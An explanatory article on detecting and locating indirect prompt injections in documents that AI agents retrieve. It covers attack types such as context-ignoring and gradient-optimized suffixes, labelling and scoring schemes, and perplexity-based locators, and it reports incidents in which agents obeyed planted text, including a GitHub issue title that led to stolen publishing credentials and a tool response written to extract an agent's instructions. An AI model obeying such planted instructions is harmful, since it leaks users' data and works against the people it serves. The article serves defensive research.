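# Locating injected instructions inside retrieved documents, token by token

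## How a retrieved document can carry commands to a language model

A large language model reads text and writes a continuation one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. Companies use these models to build assistants and agents, which open emails, fetch webpages or query databases and pass what they find to the model along with the user's request. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can therefore add text to the model's input. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a source so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. Many defences try to detect whether a document contains an injection. Localization is the finer task of marking which tokens the attacker added.

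### One sequence, no boundary

When an assistant summarizes a webpage, the model receives the user's instruction and the page as one input. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the application takes the user's instruction *s*, retrieves the external data *X*, concatenates them into a single prompt *p* = *s* ⊕ *X*, and sends it to the backend model, which carries out the task. The model then predicts each token from all the tokens before it, regardless of who wrote them.

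Older software separates commands from data more firmly. A database can receive a query through one channel and the values to search for through another, and it never executes the values. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) notes that applications built on language models have no reliable equivalent. Developers put markers around retrieved text and train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model less likely to follow a planted sentence. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with such training remain vulnerable and often lose some general usefulness. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem needs continuing work rather than a one-time fix.

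In a hypothetical case, a purchasing clerk has an email assistant that can read and send mail, and asks it to summarize a supplier's latest message. The message is 60 tokens long. Tokens 1 to 40 contain an order confirmation, the sum owed and a request to pay by Friday. Tokens 41 to 55 contain an attacker's instruction to forward a summary of the clerk's inbox to an address outside the company. Tokens 56 to 60 are the sign-off. The attacker inserted the instruction without breaking into the supplier's mail account, by writing it in a free-text delivery note that the supplier's order system copies into every confirmation.

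The 45 legitimate tokens are the host text, and the other 15 form an injected span. The request in the host text, "Pay by Friday", is addressed to the clerk, while the forwarding request in the injected span is addressed to the assistant. The input's format doesn't mark this difference, so the model has to infer it from the words.

In an experiment in *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) let expert attackers place one email in an agent's inbox. The agent then received a fixed request to summarize all mail about the bank UBS. An attempt succeeded if the agent sent those summaries to an outside address, or sent a third party a message of the attacker's choosing. With no defence running, 34% of attempts succeeded. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found real phishing emails written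 to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

A case from February 2026 involved Cline, which makes an AI coding tool and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort incoming reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an attacker put an instruction in the title of one report, and the sorting bot carried it out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes what followed. The injection, together with a weakness in how the build system cached files, reportedly yielded Cline's publishing credentials. On 17 February an unknown actor used them to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew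 it. Cline said that the release delivered no malicious code, although the actor could have used the credentials to publish any code.

### The parts of an injection and the common attacks

Jia and colleagues give the standard anatomy. Write *x* for the host text and ‖ for joining end to end. The contaminated document is then

*x* ‖ *z* ‖ *s*ₑ ‖ *x*ₑ

where *s*ₑ is the injected instruction, *x*ₑ is the injected data (the material the instruction tells the model to work on), and *z* is the separator, text placed before the instruction to make the model more likely to follow it. Some attacks add an optimized suffix *z*′ after everything else, a string of tokens that a computer search has chosen for the same purpose. The attack succeeds if the model, given the user's request followed by the contaminated document, produces the attacker's desired response or something that means the same. The formula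 puts the injection at the end of the document, but an attacker can equally place it in the middle, as in the supplier's email, or plant several.

In that email, the separator takes up tokens 41 to 44 and the instruction takes up tokens 45 to 55. There is no suffix. There is also no injected data, because the inbox to be summarized belongs to the clerk. If the attacker had also supplied a false bank account number for the assistant to copy into its summary, that number would be injected data. The distinction matters for localization because a program that searches for commands can find the instruction but miss the account number, which contains no command and would look normal in any invoice.

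Jia and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues sort the common attacks mainly by their separators:

- The naive attack has no separator and simply adds the instruction to the host text.
- The escape-character attack inserts characters such as line breaks, tabs or backspaces, to suggest that the context has changed or that the earlier text is gone.
- The context-ignoring attack opens by telling the model to disregard what came before.
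- The fake-completion attack supplies an invented answer to the user's request, so that the model treats the request as finished and turns to the next one.
- The combined attack strings several of these devices together.
- The gradient-optimized attack uses the model's own weights to calculate which separator tokens, and sometimes which suffix tokens, most raise the probability of the attacker's desired response.

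The first five attacks need no access to the model, and a person can write them by hand in a minute. The gradient-optimized attack needs a copy of the model or a closely related one. Its output may not read like language at all, because the search selects text only for its effect on the model.

Handwritten commands are easy to find on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400. Of these, 95% come from 54 templates, and 99% try to override the model's existing task. The 99% figure may be too high, because many of the search phrases were variants of the command to ignore context. The search was therefore bound to find that kind of attack and to miss an injection worded as a polite request.

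The same team ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to measure how often they complied. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models given a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup. The injections were mostly crude and mass-produced, and the task was to summarize a page. The 34% in the email experiment came from experts who could see the agent's response and try again.

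### Detecting an injection and locating it

A detector reads a whole document and returns one verdict, injected or clean. A locator returns a verdict for each token or segment. For the supplier's email a detector produces a single label, and a token-level locator produces 60, of which 15 should be positive. (How to score a locator that gets 12 of the 15 right and marks three innocent tokens is a question in itself.)

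A locator is easy to turn into a detector. Zhong and colleagues, for example, call a document injected when its longest unbroken run of marked tokens exceeds a threshold. Turning a detector into a locator is harder. The obvious method is to test every run of consecutive tokens with the detector and keep the shortest one it flags. A 60-token email has 1,830 such runs, and 835 of them contain no injected token, so a detector that errs on one clean text in a hundred would falsely flag about eight. Jia and colleagues name this accumulation of errors as one obstacle. They add that detectors learn to judge whole documents and do poorly on fragments. They also note that detectors respond mainly to the injected instruction, so the shortest flagged run may leave out the injected data.

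Locating an injected instruction is useful because detection alone usually leaves the user's task unfinished. An agent works in steps, calling a tool, reading the output and then deciding on the next call. If the defence can only flag a tool output as a whole, the usual response is to stop the agent.

Das and colleagues measured how blocking affects an agent's ability to complete tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing an email account, using online banking and booking travel, with 629 security test cases. They compared an undefended agent with one that halted whenever Sentinel, a published detector, raised a flag. Without any attacks, blocking reduced the share of tasks completed from 69% to 7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 89% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and from 79% to 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since nobody was attacking, every halt was a false alarm. In tests with attacks,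 blocking cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-4o from 35% to zero, but switching the agent off would also have prevented them.

Part of the damage comes from false positives compounding over a task. An agent that needs to read five tool outputs can complete its task only if the detector passes all five. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of clean outputs, the agent can complete only about a third of such tasks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

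The AgentDojo figures cover one detector on one benchmark, and they come from a paper that proposes a locator as the alternative. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the same detector did far less harm when there was no attack. Task completion fell from 73% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 93% to 90% for Claude. A better detector would presumably narrow the gap on AgentDojo too. But under attack on Agent Security Bench, task completion fell to zero for both models, and fewer false alarms would not fix that, because a correct alarm also stops the agent. Zhong and colleagues describe the result as a denial of service, since an attacker who fails to steer the assistant can still shut it down by planting something the detector will catch.

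One could soften the rule by discarding the flagged output and letting the agent continue. In the supplier's case, the clerk would then get no summary of the message and would not learn the sum owed or the date. A locator that marked tokens 41 to 55 would let the application delete the attacker's 15 tokens and pass on the other 45. Deleting or replacing marked tokens before the model reads the document is called sanitization. Its errors also do less harm, at least in principle, because a false alarm removes a few words of one document and the agent keeps working.

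Jia and colleagues give a second, forensic reason for locating injected words. When an application summarizes a hundred product reviews and the summary comes out strange, an investigator who knows which words were injected, and not just that the batch contains an injection, can trace them to one review and the account that posted it. In the supplier's email, the marked span coincides with the delivery note, so an investigator can conclude that the injection came through the order form and that the supplier's mail system is sound. For this purpose, the locator can run after the event and take as long as it needs, whereas a sanitizer has to process every document before the model reads it, even though most are harmless.

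Harmless documents can also be mistaken for injections. When Google scanned public webpages for injections, false positives overwhelmed the early results, and many came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues discarded about half of their 31,206 phrase matches after inspection, for much the same reason.

### Who the attacker is

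The attacker in this literature controls part of a document but not the user's request or the model. Das and colleagues assume the attacker can tamper with websites, emails, files and tool outputs, but cannot type into the user's prompt or interfere with the model's training. This rules out direct prompt injection, in which the user writes the malicious instruction. Here the user is the victim and has no interest in harming the system.

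Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker can inspect the backend model's weights, knows the user's instruction, the host text and the localization method, and can therefore design an injection to evade that method. A stranger filling in a delivery note is unlikely to know this much, but the assumption is reasonable where the model and the defence are public.

They also assume that the attacker writes only part of the data, since an entirely hostile document leaves nothing to localize. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in the web crawl, 81% came from the site's own operator rather than an outsider, often in technical headers that no visitor sees. Contributors such as people posting job advertisements accounted for 18%, and commenters for 2%. The gap is smaller when counted by site, with 179 sites containing operator-made injections and 106 containing the other kinds.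 A page whose owner planted a command may still contain the text the user came for, so locating the injection is still useful.

Sometimes a retrieved document contains almost nothing except injected instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese cloud provider whose official command-line tool returned a 7,153-byte block of text instead of the expected answer. The text was written to get any AI agent reading it to provide the computer's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would stop; there is no evidence that any agent complied. A perfect locator would have marked nearly all of the text, leaving the agent with no answer to its query.

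## What counts as an injected span and how a locator is scored

To score a locator, researchers need an answer key listing the tokens it should mark. Research groups define these tokens differently, so the same output can score well against one group's key and badly against another's. For the supplier's email, the key that seems obvious is tokens 41 to 55, which the attacker wrote.

### Three definitions of the target

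Jia and colleagues count everything the attacker added as part of the injected span, including the separator, the instruction, its data and any suffix. Zhong and colleagues label their dataset, FIPI (Fine-grained Indirect Prompt Injection), the same way. If an attack opens with a fake reply, the label covers the fake reply too.

CommandSans, a system by Das and colleagues, targets every token that is part of an instruction to an AI, no matter who wrote it. They reason that data should not contain executable instructions, so a program can remove them all, including the malicious ones, without judging intent. Besides commands, the category includes polite questions meant to make the assistant act, rules for its behaviour and descriptions of its tools. Their labelling guide even includes the statement "You are an AI assistant."

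A third definition goes by effect: a span counts if it changes what the model does. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this by deleting a piece of the input and seeing how much less likely the agent's proposed action becomes. For a piece *X*, an action *Y* and the full input *C*,

Δ_X(*Y*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

If deleting the delivery note makes the assistant much less likely to forward the inbox summary, the note has a large Δ. *AttnTrace* (2025) has a similar target, the text that led to a given output, such as a line, hidden in a research paper, that produced a favourable review.

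A large effect isn't enough to flag a piece, though, since the sum owed rightly has a large effect on the clerk's summary. Kim and colleagues therefore compare each piece's Δ with that of the user's request, and flag the piece if its effect is larger, with an adjustable margin. They do this only when the agent is about to take a consequential action, such as sending mail. In their implementation each piece is a whole tool result, so the method doesn't yet identify which tokens inside the email are responsible.

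### Where the definitions disagree

| Text in the document | Did an attacker add it? | Is it an instruction to an AI? | Does it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's "Pay by Friday" | No | No | Yes, the summary repeats it |
| A planted request that the clerk pay into a new account | Yes | No | Yes, if the summary repeats it |
| A page owner's harmless note to AI readers | No | Yes | If the model complies |
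| A planted pair of sentences for the model to compare | Yes | No | If the model does the attacker's task |
| An injection quoted in a security article | No | No | If the model mistakes it for a command |
| A planted command that the model ignores | Yes | Yes | No |

Commands to human readers are common in email, and deleting them would ruin the summary. In a sample email from Das and colleagues' training data, the sender tells a man named John to post an application, pay money into a bank account and email the receipt. The labels cover only a sentence addressed to John's email assistant. The drawback is that a planted payment request to a clerk also goes unlabelled. Checking how a request affects the summary doesn't help, because the summary repeats genuine and planted requests alike. They differ only in who wrote them, which a locator has no access to.

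Google found real notes like the page owner's when it scanned public webpages: site owners had asked AI summarizers to add relevant context. Google classed these notes as benign, but said they could easily become malicious if they added misinformation or sent readers to another site. A locator that selects text by whom it addresses would delete both versions, so the program wouldn't have to tell them apart, though the user would lose a little context when the note was harmless.

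The sentence pair is injected data from Zhong and colleagues' tests, in which the model had to check whether the two sentences meant the same thing. The pair determines the answer when the command is present but is stray text otherwise. A false claim planted without any command is even harder to label.

Das and colleagues' guide exempts quoted prompts and discussion of prompts. Khodayari and colleagues applied much the same rule when they checked their phrase matches on the web, counting a match only if it functioned as an instruction to a model rather than as descriptive, quoted or explanatory text. They made an exception for technical headers, where they counted every match. The rule is sensible, but a live injection and a quoted one can be identical word for word, so a locator has to judge from the context, which an attacker can write.

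Commands that the model ignores are common in test data. One FIPI document is a news item about a bridge, with a planted request to state the country known for the pyramids. The backend model listed the event, time, place and people, as the user had asked, and never mentioned Egypt. Zhong and colleagues' locator marked only two words and classified the document as clean, which counted as an error, although a definition based on effect would find no injection there. Without a defence, the FIPI attacks succeeded on 61% to 86% of the injected documents tested, depending on the model, so for the other 14% to 39% the answer key contains a span that did not produce the attacker's answer.

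The best definition depends on the job. An investigator tracing who planted the text needs the definition based on origin. A sanitizer can use the one based on addressee, which at least leaves visible evidence in the text. The definition based on effect is closest to actual harm, but its answer key changes with the model and the user's request.

### How researchers make the labels

The origin of each token is easy to label when researchers insert the injections themselves. Zhong and colleagues started from SEP, a dataset of 9,160 pairs of a user instruction and a clean text, and had a language model rewrite duplicate instructions until they had 10,000 distinct pairs. These are FIPI's benign instances. They then wrote 100 probes, which are simple questions with one fixed answer, such as naming the first month of the year. They applied the common attacks to these probes and inserted them at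 random positions in the clean texts, which produced 100,000 injected instances. An attack counts as successful if the model's response contains the probe's answer, such as "January". To keep this test valid, they excluded texts that already contained the answer.

Zhong and colleagues recorded the first and last character of each insertion. The backend model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, then converts these character positions into token positions. In one published example, characters 182 to 266 become tokens 39 to 66. Models split text differently, so each backend model needs its own set of token positions. Zhong and colleagues checked 1,000 random instances by hand.

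Such keys show very accurately where each token came from, but random insertion leaves traces of its own. In one example, the attack splits "challenges" into "chall" and "enges". A locator trained on this text could learn to look for broken words, which a careful attacker would not leave.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) avoids that problem by using injections captured in production. It pairs each attacked page with a control page and stores the injected text separately. But real injections have giveaways too. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, usually because someone put English text on a non-English page.

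Labelling by addressee is harder, because instructions to an AI can occur anywhere in ordinary text and no one has recorded where. Das and colleagues used GPT-4, which returns each text unchanged except for tags around the instructions. Tokens inside the tags are labelled 1 and the rest 0. The researchers reviewed 100 samples per run and found fewer than 5% mislabelled on average. With a sample this small, the estimate is imprecise. If one sample of 100 contained five errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The labeller is also vulnerable to injection. In one example from Das and colleagues, an email contained text telling any program that looks for instructions to skip certain passages, and GPT-4 left the real instructions untagged.

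Benchmarks that pool older datasets inherit those datasets' definitions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors, draws on three public collections of injections and keeps their original labels.

### Scoring the marked tokens

Suppose the attacker wrote 15 tokens of the supplier's email, and a locator marks 16 tokens, including 12 of the attacker's. It has missed three injected tokens and wrongly marked four others.

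- Precision is the share of marked tokens that are injected: 12/16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of injected tokens that the locator marked: 12/15 = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low: 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.77.

Plain accuracy, the share of all tokens labelled correctly, is much less informative. This locator labels 53 of 60 tokens correctly, or 0.88, but one that marked nothing would score 0.75. One of the variants that Das and colleagues trained reached 0.77 accuracy on AgentDojo text while finding only a quarter of the instruction tokens.

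A stricter score is intersection over union, the number of tokens in both the marked and the true span divided by the number in either. For the email it is 12/19, or 0.63. *DriftNet* (2026) uses it, along with the share of exact matches, to score predictions of which steps of an agent's run an injection has corrupted.

Jia and colleagues compare the wording of the marked text and the true injection rather than their positions. Their ROUGE-L score is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the marked text, and recall is its length divided by the length of the injection. The score is the F1 of the two. If each token counts as a word, the email again scores 0.77, provided none of the four wrongly marked tokens lengthens the match. Jia and colleagues also use a separate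 language model to measure how similar the two texts are in meaning.

Their plain precision is more lenient because it counts a marked word as correct if that word appears anywhere in the injection. If two of the four wrongly marked tokens were "the" and "to", and the injection also contained those words, precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.88.

Das and colleagues use the injection removal rate, which is the percentage of injected tokens deleted across all compromised tool outputs. For a single email it equals recall, so here it is 80%. It doesn't count deleted innocent tokens, so deleting the entire email would score 100%.

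Zhong and colleagues measure how well sanitization preserves the host text. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that the sanitized and clean texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the email, 41 host tokens and three injected ones remain after deletion. If all the tokens are different words, the score is 41/48, or 0.85. But the email would score 0.75 with the whole injection still in it, and a 1,000-token page with the same 15-token injection would score 0.985. The scores on FIPI mostly fall between 0.9 and 1.0, which is hard to interpret without the scores of the unsanitized documents.

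These numbers are hard to compare between papers. Das and colleagues report an F1 of 0.93 on AgentDojo text for the version of CommandSans with the most training data, but they compute it against labels from their own labelling model, GPT-4. The score therefore measures agreement with GPT-4 about what an instruction is, and can't be compared with a score based on insertion points.

### Overlap and safety

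The most direct test of a sanitizer is to delete the tokens it marks, run the backend model on the remaining text and measure how often the model still does what the attacker wants. This is the attack success rate after removal. Jia and colleagues use a similar measure, the model's average score on the attacker's task, because some of their tasks have graded answers. This score doesn't always fall to zero, even when exactly the injected tokens are deleted. When the user's task and the attacker's task are both to judge the sentiment of a text, the score is still 0.06, because the model's ordinary mistakes sometimes match the answer the attacker wanted.

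Overlap with the key poorly predicts attack success after the located text is removed. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which involve a workplace chat service, Jia and colleagues' locator PromptLocate had a recall of 0.73, so it missed more than a quarter of the injected words. Removing the text it located still cut attack success from 0.92 to 0.05. On the Travel tasks, recall was 0.94, but attack success after removal was similar, at 0.06.

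A Slack example from the same paper shows why. The injected text begins with an introduction presenting it as an important message from Emma Johnson to GPT-4, followed by a request to send someone a link before doing anything else, then thanks and a signature. PromptLocate marked only the request. Its recall was 0.70, but the words it missed contain no instruction. Das and colleagues' labelling guide includes an attack built on the same template, and marks the instruction as starting exactly where PromptLocate did. Against their labels, the same output would have scored close to 1.

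A locator can also have high recall and still let an attack through. Suppose an injection has 60 tokens, with 50 in a long separator and 10 in the command. A locator that marks the separator but misses the command has a recall of 0.83, yet it leaves behind a naive attack, which is an instruction with no separator. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of undefended models, naive attacks succeeded between 49% and 75% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that leftover traces may still mislead the model.

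Das and colleagues had a similar problem on BIPIA, a benchmark that includes questions about computer code. Their locator removed the malicious instructions correctly but left the accompanying malicious code in the document, and attack success fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%. On Agent Security Bench they could not measure attack success directly, so they counted an attack as successful if the locator had failed to remove the injection properly from any tool output. Given the evidence above, that estimate could be too high or too low.

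Averages over many injections also give equal weight to attacks that fail and attacks that succeed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the attacks missed by two production detectors succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught, so the detectors were no better at catching the attacks that worked. A locator's recall can likewise hide whether it is any better at finding the injections that work.

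### When injections are rare

All the scores so far assume a document that contains an injection. PromptLocate runs only on documents that something else has already flagged, so its high precision applies to words inside injected documents, while a sanitizer that runs on every document will mostly process clean ones.

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a locator marks something in 99% of injected documents and in 1% of clean ones. Out of a million documents, 100 are injected and the locator marks 99 of them. It also marks 1% of the 999,900 clean documents, which is 9,999. So 99 of the 10,098 documents it marks, or about 1%, are injected.

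Those error rates are realistic. On FIPI's test set, Zhong and colleagues' locator wrongly flagged 0.5% to 2.4% of clean documents, depending on the model, and missed 0.3% to 1.8% of injected ones. Half of the documents in that set are injected, so nearly every flag was correct. Their sanitizer also deletes runs of marked tokens too short to trigger a flag, so it may alter more clean documents than the locator flags.

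A rate of one in 10,000 may even be too high for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about one in 124,000 of the pages they searched. At that rate, the same locator would be right about fewer than one in a thousand of the documents it marks. But their phrase search was bound to miss some injections, and an executive's inbox is presumably a more attractive target than an average webpage.

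*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a detector can score well and still raise mostly false alarms. One detector ranked a random attacked run above a random clean one 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were attacked, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary clean runs and 39% of hard negatives, which are clean cases that resemble attacks. For a locator, the obvious hard negatives would be security articles.

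In the one-in-10,000 example, an investigator would need to read about 10,000 marked documents to find 99 injections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors by the share of injections they catch when they flag 1% of clean tool outputs, because clean outputs dominate in practice. This measure is stricter than accuracy, but the same 1% rate made 99% of the marks wrong in the example.

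To be correct on half the documents it marks, the locator would have to mark only about one clean document in 10,000. FIPI's test set has 5,000 clean documents, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even a locator that marked none of them could have a true rate several times higher than one in 10,000.

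## Finding spans by how surprising their words are

Gradient-optimized attacks often produce strings that no person would write, and a language model gives such strings a low probability. Measuring how surprising each token is may therefore reveal the injected ones. This takes little extra compute, because a language model already computes a probability for every possible next token as it processes a text.

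### Surprisal, perplexity and windows

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, considering the tokens before it:

*s*ᵢ = −log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of one in 20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of one in 8,100 has about 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a stretch of *n* tokens:

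PPL = exp((*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The probabilities can come from the backend model or a surrogate model. Several studies below use GPT-2, an old model small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole text and flags the text if it exceeds a threshold. This filter can miss a short injection in a long document because the host text dilutes the injection's effect on the average. Suppose a document has 500 host tokens that average 3 nats of surprisal, and an attacker appends 25 nonsense tokens that average 9 nats. The overall average is (500 × 3 + 25 × 9) / 525 ≈ 3.29 nats, so perplexity rises only from about 20 to about 27. Benign texts differ by more than that. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks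 for Language Models* (2024) reports that the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, and that changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes a real case with almost the same proportions as the example, in which a template of about 500 tokens masked a suffix of about 25.

A windowed filter avoids dilution by computing perplexity over short runs of tokens, often 10 at a time, and comparing the highest value with the threshold. A window that lies wholly inside the nonsense suffix has a perplexity of exp(9), or about 8,100. The filter also roughly locates the suffix, since the application knows which window exceeded the threshold. It is imprecise at the edges because a window with five host tokens and five suffix tokens averages 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400, which may be enough to flag the host tokens too.

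Now suppose the attacker replaces the nonsense with 25 tokens of fluent text that average 3.2 nats.

| Text appended to the document | Perplexity of the whole text | Perplexity of a window inside the appended text |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense at 9 nats per token | 27 | 8,100 |
| Fluent text at 3.2 nats per token | 20 | 25 |

Both readings for the fluent text are ordinary. A smaller window would not help, because there is no peak to find.

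### Early tests on nonsense suffixes

The first studies dealt with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A search program called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) finds a suffix that makes the model comply when the user adds it to the request. These suffixes are usually jumbles of punctuation, word fragments and stray capitals.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 prompts with GCG suffixes and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times those of the attacks. Among ordinary prompts, high values came mainly from very short ones, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or words in other languages.

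To reduce these false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length. Length helped because an attack consists of a full request plus a long suffix, while the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text. Length would be much less useful for retrieved documents, where a line of code can appear in a text of any length.

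Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, compared the whole-text filter with a windowed one on five chat models. They set each threshold at the highest score for a set of harmful requests without suffixes. Both filters caught essentially every GCG suffix, but the whole-text filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the filter with 10-token windows flagged about 9%. For one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one legitimate query in ten, and suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

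These rates would probably be worse for documents, because the windowed filter responds to the most surprising window, and a long webpage contains many more windows than a one-line instruction.

### Labelling each token

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, turned surprisal into a true locator. Their method gives each token a label *c*ᵢ, which is 1 if the token belongs to an attack and 0 if it doesn't. It assumes that ordinary tokens follow the probabilities of a language model, *p*₀,ᵢ, and that an attacker's tokens are drawn uniformly at random from all printable tokens, so that each has the same probability *p*₁. The method chooses the labels that minimize

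Σᵢ −[(1 − *c*ᵢ) log *p*₀,ᵢ + *c*ᵢ log *p*₁] + λ Σᵢ |*c*ᵢ₊₁ − *c*ᵢ| + μ Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

In the opening sum, a token labelled 0 adds its surprisal, and a token labelled 1 adds a fixed amount, −log *p*₁. The λ term adds a penalty each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens. Without it, the method would mark every rare word in text that contains no injection. The μ term adjusts how readily the method marks tokens overall, depending on how common one expects attacks to be.

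If there are 50,000 printable tokens, −log *p*₁ is about 10.8 nats. Hu and colleagues' default settings are λ = 20 and μ = −1, so marking a token adds 9.8 nats to the objective, before any penalty for label changes. Marking a single rare word with a surprisal of 15 nats in the middle of ordinary text would reduce the objective by 5.2 nats, but the two label changes would add 40, so the method leaves the word unmarked. Marking a 25-token suffix at 13 nats per token reduces the objective by about 80 nats and adds only 20 for a single label change, since the suffix runs to the end of the text, so the method marks it.

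Whether the method finds an attack therefore depends on where the attack is. Marking a run of 10 tokens at 13 nats each saves about 32 nats, which is more than the penalty for one change but less than the penalty for two. The method would mark this run at the end of a document but miss it in the middle, where attackers often place an injection. A lower λ would fix this but cause more false alarms on rare words.

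A 60-token email has 2⁶⁰ possible labellings, too many to compare one by one. Hu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works through the text from left to right. At each token, it stores the lowest score of any labelling so far that ends in 0 and the lowest score of any that ends in 1. Each new pair of scores depends only on the previous pair, the current token's surprisal and the penalties. At the end of the text, the program takes the lower of the two scores and traces back the choices that led to it. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. A second version of the method uses the same terms to compute the probability that each token belongs to an attack, which an application could display as a heat map.

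Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. With the smallest GPT-2, it classified all 214 correctly. At the token level, precision was 0.89, recall 0.98 and intersection over union 0.88. Larger models with tuned settings raised intersection over union above 0.99. They chose those settings to maximize that score and describe only one small dataset, so the tuned figures may be optimistic.

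The larger limitation is that the method assumes an attack looks like random tokens. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that perplexity is the optimal statistic for deciding whether tokens are uniformly random or come from the reference model. Random tokens average at least 10.8 nats under any model in the example above, so Hu and colleagues' method is well suited to finding them. But if an attacker writes sentences, the injected text fits the method's description of ordinary text better than its description of an attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on how attackers generate their prompts and may need revision if that changes.

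### Google's test on injected emails

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter against instructions injected into a retrieved email. A user asks Google's model Gemini to summarize the email, and the injection tries to make Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The filter measured the perplexity of the email alone, since that is the part an attacker can write, and rejected the whole email if the perplexity was too high.

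One of the attacks, called Beam Search, starts with a plain request for the private information. If the model doesn't comply, the program adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that raise the probability of success. Shi and colleagues fixed the filter's threshold using a set of harmless emails and measured how many Beam Search emails it caught:

| Model under attack | Injected emails caught | Harmless emails flagged |
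|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with attacks developed on the smaller model Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.6% |

They also tried different window sizes, and 20 tokens worked best. At that size, the method caught 81% of the attacks with no false alarms, and 90.5% with false alarms on 0.5% of harmless emails.

The filter did poorly on Actor Critic, an attack in which one language model proposes readable injections and another suggests improvements. Shi and colleagues give no detection rate for this attack, but they expect the defence to work only against text that people can't interpret. They also warn of false alarms on emails that contain code, URLs or mathematics, because such material is naturally surprising. They doubt that one threshold and one window size would suit every topic.

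A surprisal locator would also miss part of the injection in Beam Search emails. The published example is a readable request followed by a run of unrelated words and programming terms, and the locator would mark only the run. Deleting the run might be enough to protect the model that had resisted the plain request, but the remaining request is a naive attack that a more compliant model could still obey.

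### Attacks that read like ordinary text

An attacker who knows about the filter can also search for text with low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested this by having GCG minimize (1 − α) × attack loss + α × perplexity loss, where a higher α puts more weight on fluency. At α = 0.1, the attacks almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and they worked no better than a harmful request with no suffix. The optimizer could not find strings that were both fluent and effective. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

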